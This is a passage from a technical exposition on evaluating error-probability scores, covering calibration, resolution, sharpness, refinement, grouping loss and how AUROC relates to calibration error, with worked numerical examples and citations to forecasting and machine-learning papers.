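A perfectly calibrated list with at least two different values gives at least some separation between errors and correct outputs, but the separation can be negligible. Suppose that 5,000 outputs have the value 0.099 and 495 of them are errors, while the other 5,000 have the value 0.101 and 505 of them are errors. This list is perfectly calibrated, but its RES is one millionth and its AUROC is 0.503.

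### Merging groups keeps calibration and loses resolution

Take two groups of a calibrated list, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ outputs and error rates $r_1$ and $r_2$. If we merge them and state their pooled error rate, the list stays calibrated. RES, however, falls by

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n\,(n_1+n_2)}\,(r_1-r_2)^2.$$

Merging two groups lowers RES unless their error rates were already equal. Foster and Hart explain this in terms of splitting a group. The mean squared distance of a group's outcomes from a fixed number is smallest when that number is the group's average. Splitting a group and measuring each part from its own average therefore never increases the variance within groups, so merging never reduces it. Since RES is UNC minus this variance, merging never increases RES.

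Merging the two groups of score B gives score A and removes all of B's resolution, which was 0.16 × 0.40² = 0.0256.

We can also remove only part of the information in B's values. If we change the value to 0.10 for half of the outputs in each of B's groups, with errors split in proportion, the list has 4,000 outputs at 0.02, 1,000 at 0.42 and 5,000 at 0.10. It is still perfectly calibrated, but RES drops to 0.0128 and AUROC drops from 0.856 to 0.767. Changing a larger or smaller share gives other values of RES between 0 and 0.0256, while ECE stays at 0.

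A developer can therefore lower ECE by discarding information. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) did this on purpose with a vision transformer, a popular image classifier. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 labelled photographs and used that accuracy as the confidence for each of 40,000 others. For comparison, they tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the network's raw outputs by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities. Neither change altered the predicted labels, so accuracy stayed at 85.14 percent.

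| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the classifier gave it | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.654 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.568 |
| The same for every photograph | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.447 |

The constant has by far the lowest ECE, but the worst Brier and logarithmic scores. Those two scores cover the probabilities of all 1,000 possible labels, so Chidambaram and Ge had to divide the probability not given to the predicted label evenly among the other 999. About nine tenths of the constant's logarithmic score of 1.447 comes from misclassified photographs, where the true label received a probability of only around 0.00015. The worse scores therefore partly reflect lost information about the alternative labels, as well as lost information about which predictions were wrong. AUROC for right against wrong predictions would isolate the loss of information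 about errors, and Chidambaram and Ge agree that it would expose the constant's failure to identify them.

They point out that many influential papers report mainly, or only, accuracy and ECE, which together cannot reveal that a confidence score is constant. They don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which others have confirmed, but recommend always adding a proper scoring rule. This is good advice, but a constant can still win under such a rule, as score A does against score C on the Brier score. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives a more striking artificial example, in which the true probability of an event is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55. The forecaster states the correct probability except when it is 0.55, and then says 1. That one error makes REL (0.034) larger than RES (0.029), so always forecasting 0.30 gets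 a better Brier score.

### Calibration without any knowledge of the process

A forecaster must at least know the base rate to produce score A. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing the base rate or assuming that it is stable.

In online calibration, the forecaster states a probability for one output at a time and learns whether it was wrong before the next. An opponent chooses the outcomes. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual version of this opponent, who sees everything the forecaster does except the random draws.

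If the forecaster doesn't randomise, the opponent can work out each stated error probability in advance. The opponent then makes the output right if that probability is 0.5 or more and wrong otherwise, so every stated value is at least 0.5 away from the error rate among the outputs that received it. Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster that randomises can bring its stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed error rates in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

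A fairly simple method called forecast hedging achieves this. Suppose the forecaster uses only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and records the error rate for each. If some value matches its recorded error rate exactly, the forecaster states it. If none does, then 0 must have been too low and 1 too high, so there must be two neighbouring values, say 0.3 and 0.4, where the lower has been too low so far and the higher too high. The forecaster picks one of these at random. A wrong output makes the record worse if the forecaster said 0.3 and better if the forecaster said 0.4, while a right output does the opposite. With suitable odds the expected effects nearly cancel, so the opponent gains almost nothing by choosing either a wrong or a right output.

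Foster and Hart give a bound on how quickly a randomised forecaster becomes calibrated. If the forecaster uses $m$ different values, and every number between 0 and 1 is within about $\delta$ of one of them, then for some such method the expected REL after $t$ outputs is at most

$$\delta^2 + m\,\frac{\ln t + 1}{t}.$$

With the eleven values above, δ is 0.05. The bound is 0.014 after 10,000 outputs and 0.003 after a million. Score C has a REL of 0.0277, so someone who knows nothing about the component can expect a REL at most about half as large over the same number of outputs.

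*Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone cannot distinguish real expertise from uninformative procedures. The result requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, which limits its use in practice because many components run without anyone checking each output. But on a fixed set of outputs, a constant score equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated, so no elaborate method is needed.

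Calibration is still useful, and Foster and Hart say explicitly that forecasts should have it. Their later paper *Proper Calibeating* gives one reason. It proves that calibration is equivalent to a guarantee that people who act on the forecasts could not, in the long run, have done better by consistently choosing a different action whenever they saw a particular forecast. This holds for every bounded measure of gains and losses. The guarantee is rather weak for score A, which gives every output the same forecast, so the only alternative it covers is treating all 10,000 outputs another way.

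### Calibeating

A forecaster can always become calibrated by ignoring what they know, so Foster and Hart asked whether calibration is possible without losing that knowledge. They measure the knowledge by Sanders's within-group variance, which they call the *refinement score*. A new forecaster "calibeats" an existing one if the new Brier score is no higher than the old refinement score, which means it improves on the old Brier score by at least the old REL.

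This is easy in hindsight, because it is the same recalibration that turns C into B. But the new forecaster has to state a number for each output as it arrives, before the observed error rates are known.

The simplest solution is to forecast the error rate so far among outputs with the same original value. If score C gives an output 0.05, and 42 of the 100 earlier outputs with that value were wrong, the new forecast is 0.42. Foster and Hart prove that the resulting Brier score exceeds the original refinement score by at most $m(\ln t+1)/t$, where $m$ is now the number of different original values. For score C this is about 0.002 after 10,000 outputs, so the new Brier score is at most 0.0664, compared with C's 0.0921, even if an opponent chooses the order of the outputs. Pulling early forecasts slightly towards 0.5 cuts the bound on the excess to a quarter. The method uses the original values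 only to group the outputs, so labels such as "easy" and "hard" would work as well as probabilities.

The new forecasts may not be calibrated. The running error rates keep changing, so the forecaster may state many different numbers only once or twice each, and each number then forms its own tiny group. Foster and Hart fix this by combining the method with randomised forecasting, applied separately within each original group. Apart from a small error, the new forecaster is then calibrated and its refinement is at least as good as the original's. This weakens the guarantee over short runs. With C's two groups and the eleven values from before, the bound on the excess is 0.025 after 10,000 outputs and falls to 0.003 after a million.

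Calibeating score A achieves nothing beyond ordinary calibration, because score A has only one original group. Calibeating is only guaranteed to preserve the resolution a score already has. This fits Zhu and Ebert's rule for weather forecasters that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

A forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under every other bounded proper scoring rule, but *Proper Calibeating* shows that calibeating does not carry over this way. In its example, two forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and one calibeats the other under the Brier score but not under another bounded rule, because which forecaster's groups are more informative depends on the rule. To guarantee calibeating under all bounded proper rules at once, the new forecaster has to track the groups formed by the old and new forecasts together.

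### When almost every output is right

Real systems rarely attach the same number to every output, but some come close. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small language models 524 trivia questions and had them state a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. On average, the stated confidence was 95 percent or more for 91.7 percent of the answers, and two of the models never went below 50 percent. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. The models were not calibrated, since only 59 to 76 percent of their answers were correct, but recalibration would mostly just have moved the large group of high-confidence answers to a number closer to their actual accuracy. Cacioli used a single short prompt and models with at most 9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models or better prompts.

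Scores can also be nearly constant because errors are rare. Suppose the developers improve the hypothetical component until only 100 of its 10,000 outputs are wrong. The base rate is now 0.01, so the values of any calibrated score must average 0.01. At most 1,000 outputs can then have a value of 0.1 or more, and at most 200 can have a value of 0.5 or more. The great majority of the values must therefore be small, however good the score is.

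UNC is now 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. RES cannot exceed this, so a score that identified every error with certainty would improve on the constant by only 0.0099. Three possible scores for the improved component show how little room is left:

| Predicted error probabilities | Brier score | Logarithmic score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every output | 0.0100 | infinite | 0.5 |
| 0.01 for every output | 0.0099 | 0.0560 | 0.5 |
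| 0.042 for 2,000 outputs (84 wrong), 0.002 for 8,000 (16 wrong) | 0.0096 | 0.0464 | 0.823 |

Comparing these three Brier scores with the 0.0644 that score B had on the original component is misleading because the base rates differ, as they did for Yates's two diagnosticians. Hoessly gives the same warning about clinical models. Next to 0.0644, all three scores look excellent, including that of a forecaster who claims that errors never happen and whose ECE is only 0.01.

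The two-group score in the table is clearly useful, because checking the 2,000 outputs with the higher value finds 84 of the 100 errors. Yet its Brier score is only 2.6 percent better than the constant's. Score B also puts 84 percent of the errors into a fifth of the outputs, but its Brier score is 28 percent better than that of its constant.

*The problem with the Brier score* makes the related criticism that the Brier score hardly penalises forecasts of zero for rare events. If the true error probability is 0.01, stating 0 adds 0.0001 to the expected penalty, while stating 0.03 adds 0.0004. A forecaster who rules out errors therefore gets a better Brier score than one who overestimates them somewhat, though many people would prefer the second forecaster. The paper concludes that one should not use the Brier score to calibrate forecasts, which seems too strong, because the score is still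 strictly proper. But for a component that is rarely wrong, the logarithmic score separates the three forecasters much better, and it puts the two-group score 17 percent ahead of the constant.

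## Resolution, sharpness, refinement and ranking told apart

"Discrimination" and its near-synonyms refer to several properties that usually occur together, but a score can have one and completely lack another. Two more scores for the invented component help show the differences. Score D picks out a small group of very risky outputs. Score E is score B with its two numbers swapped, so the group with most of the errors gets the *lower* predicted error probability.

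| Score | Outputs | Wrong among them | Predicted error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |
| D | the other 9,600 | 640 | 0.0667 |
| E | the same 8,000 as in B | 160 | 0.42 |
| E | the same 2,000 as in B | 840 | 0.02 |

### Sharpness

*Sharpness* is the spread of the stated values, usually measured here by their variance, Var(S). One can compute it without checking any outputs. *Resolution* is how much the observed error rate varies across those values, Var(E[Y|S]), so computing it requires the outcomes.

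| Score | Sharpness | Resolution | REL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.0256 | 0.0256 | 0 | 0.856 |
| C | 0.0004 | 0.0256 | 0.0277 | 0.856 |
| D | 0.0267 | 0.0267 | 0 | 0.678 |
| E | 0.0256 | 0.0256 | 0.16 | 0.144 |

Sharpness has no value on its own, because anyone can produce it without knowing which outputs are wrong. Suppose someone picks 1,000 outputs at random, 100 of them wrong, and states an error probability of 1 for all those 1,000 and 0 for every other output. The variance of the stated probabilities is 0.09, the highest possible when they average 0.10. But both groups have an error rate of 0.10, so RES is 0, and the Brier score is 0.18, twice that of score A.

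In a calibrated list, every stated value equals the observed error rate of the items given that value, so sharpness and resolution are equal. But equal sharpness and resolution do not guarantee calibration. Score E has both equal and is still badly miscalibrated, because each group's stated value is the other group's observed error rate.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, turned this into the principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. They studied forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a quantity such as wind speed. In their simulation, each of 10,000 rounds draws a random centre for a bell curve and then draws the outcome from that curve. One forecaster knows the curve, one always states the long-run distribution of outcomes, and two others know the centre but distort their forecasts in different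 ways. A standard calibration check tests whether a tenth of the outcomes fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution. All four pass almost perfectly, but their sharpness differs a lot. The average width of a 90 percent interval is 3.29 for the forecaster who knows the curve and 4.65 for the one who states the long-run distribution, with the other two in between.

For outputs that are either right or wrong, the principle follows from Murphy's identity. If REL is 0, then RES equals Var(S) and the Brier score is UNC − Var(S), so the sharpest calibrated list has the best Brier score. Gneiting and his co-authors deliberately left open which kind of calibration their general conjecture needed. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* reports that Alexander Tsyplakov later proved the conjecture for the kind used here, in which outcomes match the forecast among all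 cases that received the same forecast. The paper also criticises the principle for applying only to perfectly calibrated forecasts, which are rare in practice. It proposes jointly minimising miscalibration and maximising resolution instead, which works for any forecast.

"Sharpness" has more than one meaning. Gneiting and colleagues define it as the concentration of each forecast distribution, and for a yes-or-no event a concentrated forecast is one close to 0 or 1. The average of $p(1-p)$ measures this, with lower values meaning sharper forecasts. It is 0.0644 for score B and 0.0103 for score C, so C is much sharper than B by this measure, but much less sharp by the table's measure. For calibrated lists the two measures always agree, because the average of $p(1-p)$ is then UNC − Var(S). They disagree about C because all of its values are far too low. Bröcker notes that some writers also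 call the resolution term "sharpness".

### Ranking

Ranking is the order of the stated values, and it is all that AUROC uses. Resolution ignores that order and uses the values only to group the outputs. Score E therefore has the same resolution as B. Its AUROC is 0.144, or one minus B's 0.856, because E reverses every pair that B orders correctly. A reviewer who trusted score E would check the 8,000 outputs marked 0.42, find 160 errors and miss the other 840.

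Meteorologists accept this. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from an international working group, says that a forecast system has resolution if it separates one type of outcome from another, "even if the forecasts are wrong". *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* gives a similar example in which the quantity being forecast is the sum of a part the forecaster knows and a part nobody can predict, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A forecaster who states the known part with the wrong sign has a resolution of 1, the same as one who gets the sign right. The mean squared error is 5 with the wrong sign, 1 with the right sign and 2 for a forecast that is always 0.

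Recalibration can turn score E back into score B only if the method can swap the two numbers, and many methods can't. Isotonic regression, a popular example, finds the best-fitting values that never decrease as the original values rise. Applied to score E, it would give both groups 0.10, which is score A, and so remove all the resolution.

### Refinement

Foster and Hart used "refinement" for the variance within groups, and in Murphy and Winkler's split it meant Var(S). DeGroot and Fienberg's *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983) instead uses it to compare two calibrated forecasters. The first is *at least as refined* as the second if adding noise to the first one's forecasts can produce forecasts like the second one's.

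To make this exact, let $\nu_1(x)$ be the share of outputs to which the first forecaster gives the value $x$, and $\nu_2(y)$ the share to which the second gives $y$. The noise is a rule $h(y\mid x)$, the probability of replacing $x$ with $y$, and it may not depend on whether the output is wrong. The definition requires a rule for which, at every $y$,

$$\sum_x h(y\mid x)\,\nu_1(x)=\nu_2(y), \qquad \sum_x h(y\mid x)\,x\,\nu_1(x)=y\,\nu_2(y).$$

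The first equation makes each new value appear as often as it does in the second forecaster's list, and the second equation makes the new values calibrated. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, compares the rule to a noisy channel. The channel reproduces the statistical pattern of the second forecaster's predictions but not the individual predictions.

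For example, we can toss a coin for each output under score B, keeping the value on heads and replacing it with 0.10 on tails. On average this gives the half-blurred list from the previous section, so B is more refined than that list. Replacing every value with 0.10 gives score A, the least refined list of all. The most refined forecaster states only 0 and 1 and is always right.

Refinement is only a *partial order*, so it cannot rank every pair of forecasters. Scores B and D are both calibrated, but neither is at least as refined as the other. Adding noise to a score mixes its groups, so the error rate in any new group is a weighted average of the old rates. Mixing B's rates of 0.02 and 0.42 cannot produce D's 0.90, and mixing D's rates of 0.0667 and 0.90 cannot produce B's 0.02.

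If one calibrated expert is at least as refined as another, DeGroot says, anyone choosing between their predictions should prefer the first expert's, whatever the decision. The choice between B and D depends on the decision. Suppose that an undetected error causes a loss of 1 and that checking an output causes a loss of some fraction of that. An output is then worth checking when its error probability is above that fraction.

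| Cost of one check | Total cost with B | Total cost with D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 260 (check 2,000, miss 160 errors) | 500 (check all 10,000) |
| 0.30 | 760 (check 2,000, miss 160 errors) | 760 (check 400, miss 640 errors) |
| 0.50 | 1,000 (check none) | 840 (check 400, miss 640 errors) |

B is better when checks are cheap, and D is better when they are expensive.

Lorenz curves can test whether one calibrated score is more refined than another. Each curve ranks outputs from the lowest predicted error probability to the highest and plots the share of all errors that falls in the safest 10 percent, the safest 20 percent and so on. The more refined score has a curve that is nowhere higher than the other's. The curves for B and D cross, so neither is more refined. The safest 80 percent of outputs contain 16 percent of the errors under B and about 53 percent under D, but the safest 96 percent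 contain about 83 percent under B and only 64 percent under D. Delong and Wüthrich remark that Lorenz curves that do not cross are very rare in practice, so refinement will often fail to rank two predictors. For curves that cross once, as these do, they derive weaker conditions under which one predictor is still better for a restricted family of penalties.

### Why a more refined forecaster wins under every proper scoring rule

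A calibrated forecaster's expected penalty on outputs with the value $p$ is the entropy $e(p)$, the lowest that any stated probability could achieve there. For each fixed stated probability, the expected penalty is a straight line in $p$. The entropy is the minimum of these lines, so it is concave, which means that its value at an average of several points is at least the average of its values at those points. Noise replaces the error rates of separate groups with their average, so it cannot lower the expected penalty. Under a strictly proper rule, noise raises the penalty whenever the groups' rates differ.

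*Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) extends the result from yes-or-no events to forecasts of the mean of any quantity. When neither forecaster is more refined than the other, the choice of scoring rule can decide which one ranks higher. Bröcker thought this plausible, and B and D are an example. D has the better Brier score (0.0633 against 0.0644), but B has the better logarithmic score (0.2145 against 0.2481).

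Bröcker's own result also covers forecasters who are not calibrated. One forecast is *sufficient* for another if adding noise to it can reproduce the other's relation to the outcomes, and the stated numbers need not mean anything. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the recalibrated versions of the two forecasts. If the first is sufficient for the second, then

$$\text{RES}_1-\text{RES}_2=E\big[d(\pi_2,\pi_1)\big]\ge 0$$

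for every strictly proper scoring rule, where $d$ is the divergence from Bröcker's general decomposition. Scores B, C and E are all sufficient for one another, because a simple change of labels turns any of them into any other. Sufficiency says nothing about the total penalty of uncalibrated forecasts. C is sufficient for A, for instance, and still has the worse Brier score.

These comparisons all treat each forecaster separately, but a less refined forecaster may still know something that a more refined one doesn't. DeGroot gives an example in which two calibrated experts only ever say 25 or 75 percent, yet anyone who hears both knows for certain whether the event will happen. This happens if, for example, the event occurs exactly when the experts agree, and out of every 16 cases they both say 75 percent in nine, both say 25 percent in one and disagree in six. Each expert then says 75 percent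 in twelve cases, and the event occurs in nine of them. Averaging the two forecasts would be a poor way to combine them, because when both experts say 25 percent, the average is also 25 percent but the event is certain.

### Grouping loss

Each of those experts assigns the same number to cases with completely different prospects. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example. A calibrated classifier predicts a cancer risk of 0.6 for each person in a group, and 60 percent of them have cancer. But the cancer rate could be 100 percent in one half of the group and 20 percent in the other. The stated risk would then be wrong for everyone in the group.

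Let $Q$ be the true error probability of an output given everything observable about it, such as the image that the component had to label. The *grouping loss* measures how much $Q$ varies among outputs with the same stated value. For the Brier score it is the average variance of $Q$ within groups, and it forms one part of the within-group variance of the outcomes:

$$\text{UNC}-\text{RES}=\underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Q\mid S)\big]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{E\big[Q(1-Q)\big]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

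Adding REL to either side gives the full Brier score. For score B the left-hand side is 0.0644, and we can't tell from REL and RES how much of that is irreducible and how much is grouping loss. All of it is irreducible, and nobody could do better, if all outputs in each of B's groups carry the same risk. But if the images fully determine which labels are wrong, all of it is grouping loss and a perfect score is possible in principle. The "true" probability therefore depends on what one counts as observable. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) describes grouping loss as a gap between the observable information and the information that the calibrated score uses.

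Suppose that B's riskier group consists of 1,000 blurred images, of which 740 are wrongly labelled, and 1,000 clear images, of which 100 are wrongly labelled. B assigns 0.42 to every image in the group, which is 0.32 too low for the blurred images and 0.32 too high for the clear ones. These errors cancel, so the group looks perfectly calibrated. The grouping loss is at least 0.2 × 0.32², or about 0.0205, which is nearly a third of B's Brier score. It could be larger, because the risk of a wrong label may also vary among the blurred images.

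Perez-Lebel and colleagues also estimate the grouping loss this way. They use a decision tree to divide outputs with similar confidence into regions based on the network's internal representation of each input, then compare the regions' error rates on data the tree has not seen. Correcting for chance variation and for the grouping of nearby confidence values gives a lower bound on the loss.

They tested 15 image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. On 30,000 pictures of things such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami, most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not remove it. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated overall after isotonic regression but strongly overconfident on one part of the pictures and underconfident on the rest. The classifiers had little or no grouping loss on photographs like the training data. A language model that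 judged the topics of questions showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on five unfamiliar topics and no evidence of it on the five it had trained on. The negative results are weaker evidence than the positive ones because the method gives only a lower bound on grouping loss, and its decision tree can miss differences that exist. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same idea to language models' confidence in their answers.

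### Day and night

A score's discrimination can come entirely from differences between groups of inputs. Suppose that B's 8,000 safer outputs are labels for daytime images and its 2,000 riskier ones are labels for night images. The pooled AUROC is still 0.856, but the AUROC within each group is 0.5. Every daytime label has a score of 0.02 and every night label has a score of 0.42, so all comparisons between wrong and right labels within a group are ties.

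The pooled figure comes from comparing night images with daytime ones. Of the 9 million pairs of one wrong and one right output, 6,771,200 combine a daytime image with a night image, and the output for the night image is the wrong one in 97 percent of those. The other 2,228,800 pairs come from the same condition, and score B can't order any of them. Score B only identifies the condition, so the time of day would rank the outputs equally well.

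Checking calibration separately for each condition would not reveal the problem. B's forecasts match the error rates of 2 percent by day and 42 percent at night, so B is perfectly calibrated in both conditions. Resolution would reveal the problem only if it were measured against each condition's own error rate, a tougher benchmark that lowers RES to 0.

Score B may still be useful, because it gives a good reason to send every night image to a human or not to run the component after dark. But the human can't use it to decide which of the 2,000 night labels to check first. If the component ran only at night, B would be as uninformative as score A.

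If the night images are the 1,000 blurred and 1,000 clear ones from before, a better score could assign 0.74 to the blurred images and 0.10 to the clear ones, and leave the daytime values unchanged. This raises the AUROC at night from 0.5 to 0.828. The pooled AUROC rises only from 0.856 to 0.891, because most pairs compare a day image with a night image, and B already ordered nearly all of those correctly.

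## How AUROC relates to calibration error

AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted error probabilities. If we replace every value $p$ in a list with $g(p)$, where $g$ is a strictly increasing function, higher values stay higher and ties stay ties. Each of the 9 million pairs of one wrong and one right output then counts as before, so AUROC stays the same. The whole ROC curve also stays the same, as Dimitriadis and colleagues point out. Resolution doesn't change either, because the groups are the same.

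ECE can change greatly while AUROC stays the same. Scores B and C both have an AUROC of 0.856, but B has an ECE of 0 and C has an ECE of 0.089. Replacing B's two values with 0.998 and 0.999 raises its ECE to 0.898 without changing its AUROC. *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* (Cook, 2007) gives the example of a medical model that assigns 0.52 to everyone who has the disease and 0.51 to everyone else. Its AUROC is a perfect 1. If a score assigned 0.52 to the component's wrong outputs and 0.51 to its right ones, its ECE would be 0.507 and its Brier score 0.257, nearly three times that of score A.

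It follows that recalibration with a strictly increasing function cannot raise AUROC. It can turn C into B, but it cannot separate outputs that had the same value or put misordered outputs in the right order. (Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring values, so it may change AUROC somewhat.)

Temperature scaling, a popular correction, however, preserves the order of the confidences when there are only two possible labels, but not necessarily when there are more. Suppose a classifier gives its chosen label a probability of 0.55 on one image, with a single rival label at 0.45. On another image, the chosen label has 0.60 and forty rivals have 0.01 each. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The two confidences become 0.525 and 0.162, so the second image now has the lower confidence.

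A change in the base rate can spoil calibration without affecting AUROC. Suppose that only 500 of the component's 10,000 outputs are now wrong, but 84 percent of the wrong outputs and 12.9 percent of the right ones still have B's higher value. AUROC remains 0.856 because it compares a random wrong output with a random right one. But the error rates in B's two groups fall to about 0.010 and 0.255, so B's unchanged values now have an ECE of 0.036.

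The standard correction multiplies the odds of every predicted error probability by the same number, the new odds of an error divided by the old (here 0.474). This restores calibration, and because the change is strictly increasing, it does not change AUROC. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) describes the correction as popular in credit risk management, where lenders can often estimate how many borrowers will default long before they learn which ones.

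AUROC ignores the values of the stated probabilities and uses only their order, so it cannot reward a forecaster for stating honest probabilities. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, shows that it does not always reward an honest ranking either. Applied to the component, his example has four outputs and three possible cases: only the first two outputs are wrong (probability 1/2), only the third is wrong (7/16), or only the fourth is wrong (1/16). The honest ranking puts the first two outputs on top, because each is wrong with probability 1/2, and its expected AUROC is 0.646. Moving the third output to the top raises the expected AUROC to 0.688, because AUROC divides by the number of pairs, so a pair counts for more when there is only one error. Byrne calls the example contrived, and proves that the honest ranking is best if errors are independent or if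 the forecaster knows their number beforehand.

### Good and bad combinations

All four combinations of good or bad calibration with good or bad discrimination are possible:

| Predicted error probabilities | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Score B | 0 | 0.856 |
| Score A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score C | 0.089 | 0.856 |
| 0.30 for every output | 0.20 | 0.5 |

Real forecasts show the same variety. In Dimitriadis and colleagues' comparison of solar-flare forecasts, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts had a REL of 0.006 and a RES of 0.073. The Korean Space Weather Agency's were almost as well calibrated (0.007) but had less than half the resolution (0.035). For stronger flares, Trinity College Dublin's forecasts discriminated well but were persistently too high. An economist who regularly estimated the chance of a fall in US output did badly on both calibration and discrimination.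 For forecasts two quarters ahead, the economist's REL was 0.043 and RES only 0.013, so repeating the average frequency would have given a better Brier score.

A model can have a higher AUROC but worse calibration for one group of people than for another. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined a standard score for the risk of dying in hospital after admission to intensive care. AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the predictions were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and had almost no calibration loss for Caucasian patients. A hospital that looked only at AUROC would have misjudged which group's predicted risks were more accurate.

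### The AUROC that a calibrated score must have

AUROC does not measure calibration, but if we know that a forecaster is calibrated, we can compute its AUROC from its scores. Suppose we know that B is calibrated and that it assigns 0.02 to 8,000 outputs and 0.42 to 2,000. The two groups then contain 160 and 840 errors, and we can calculate the AUROC from these counts without checking any outputs. Tasche uses the term *implied AUC* for an AUROC computed this way, from the distribution of the scores and the error probability at each score.

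There is a simple formula for it. Draw two outputs independently and let $S$ and $S'$ be their predicted error probabilities. If the score is calibrated, the first output is wrong and the second right with probability $S(1-S')$. Averaged over all draws, this is $\pi(1-\pi)$. AUROC counts 1 if the wrong output has the higher value, 1/2 for a tie and 0 otherwise. Let $\operatorname{sgn}(S-S')$ be 1, 0 or −1 in these three cases. Then

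$$\text{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{E\big[S(1-S')\operatorname{sgn}(S-S')\big]}{2\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

The two draws are interchangeable, so swapping $S$ and $S'$ does not change the expectation in the numerator. It does change the sign of $\operatorname{sgn}(S-S')$. Averaging the original and the swapped version gives

$$\tfrac12 E\big[\big(S(1-S')-S'(1-S)\big)\operatorname{sgn}(S-S')\big] = \tfrac12 E\big[(S-S')\operatorname{sgn}(S-S')\big] = \tfrac12 E|S-S'|,$$

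because the products $SS'$ cancel. The result, next to the corresponding formula for resolution, is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{E|S-S'|}{4\pi(1-\pi)}, \qquad \text{RES} = \tfrac12 E\big[(S-S')^2\big].$$

The second formula holds because RES is the variance of a calibrated score, and a variance is half the mean squared difference between two independent draws.

For score B, the two draws come from different groups with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32, and their values then differ by 0.40. The mean absolute difference is therefore 0.32 × 0.40, or 0.128. Dividing this by 4 × 0.09 gives 0.356, and adding one half gives an AUROC of 0.856, which matches the result from counting pairs. RES is half of 0.32 × 0.40², or 0.0256.

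The division by $\pi(1-\pi)$ means that the same spread of values gives a higher AUROC when errors are rare. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (Stern, 2021) compares two groups of patients, each with risks spread evenly over a range of width 0.02. AUROC is 0.668 when the range is 0 to 0.02 and 0.507 when it is 0.49 to 0.51, although RES is about 0.00003 in both cases. AUROC can still stay the same when the base rate changes, as in the earlier example, because the calibrated values there moved closer together as errors became rarer, whereas Stern keeps their spread fixed.

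### Comparing implied and observed AUROC

We can put any list of predictions into the formula, using the average prediction in place of $\pi$, and compare the result with the AUROC we observe once someone has checked the outputs. The formula gives the AUROC the list would have if it were calibrated, so if the two values differ by more than chance can explain, the list is miscalibrated.

Dimitriadis and colleagues give an example, for another purpose, with a large gap between the observed and implied AUROC. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but an underconfident forecaster shrinks them to values between 0.375 and 0.625. The shrinking preserves their order, so the observed AUROC is 0.833, the same as for the true probabilities. The implied AUROC is only 0.583. The stated values span a quarter of the true range, so the implied AUROC exceeds one half by only a quarter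 as much as the observed AUROC does. If an overconfident forecaster spreads the values too widely, the implied AUROC will be higher than the observed one.

Agreement between the two numbers is much weaker evidence. Score C implies an AUROC of 0.867, very close to the observed 0.856, even though it understates the number of errors by a factor of nine. One would notice C's mistake by comparing its average prediction, 0.0108, with the base rate. But a list can pass both of these checks and still be wrong:

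| Outputs | Wrong among them | Observed error rate | Predicted error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 2,500 | 650 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The average prediction is correct at 0.10, and the implied and observed AUROC are both 0.729. But the ECE is 0.04, and 100 of the 2,500 outputs listed as certain to be right are wrong.

Insurers have the same problem with a popular measure of miscalibration. They rank customers by predicted claims and, using that ranking, draw one Lorenz curve for predicted claims and one for actual claims. The measure is the area between the curves, counted as positive where one curve is higher and negative where the other is. When outcomes are yes-or-no and the average prediction is correct, this area equals, up to sign, $1-\pi$ times the gap between implied and observed AUROC. Delong and Wüthrich show that it can be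 zero for a miscalibrated prediction, because the curves may cross and the areas on either side of the crossing can then cancel.

This happens in the table. According to the predictions, the safest quarter of outputs should contain none of the errors, but it contains 10 percent of them. The safest three quarters should contain 45 percent, but they contain 35 percent. Delong and Wüthrich propose squaring the distance between the curves before adding it up, so that positive and negative differences can't cancel. If the average prediction is correct, their squared measure is zero only when the predictions are calibrated. They still prefer REL, because the weights in both area measures depend on the predictions being evaluated.

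### How high a calibrated score's AUROC can go

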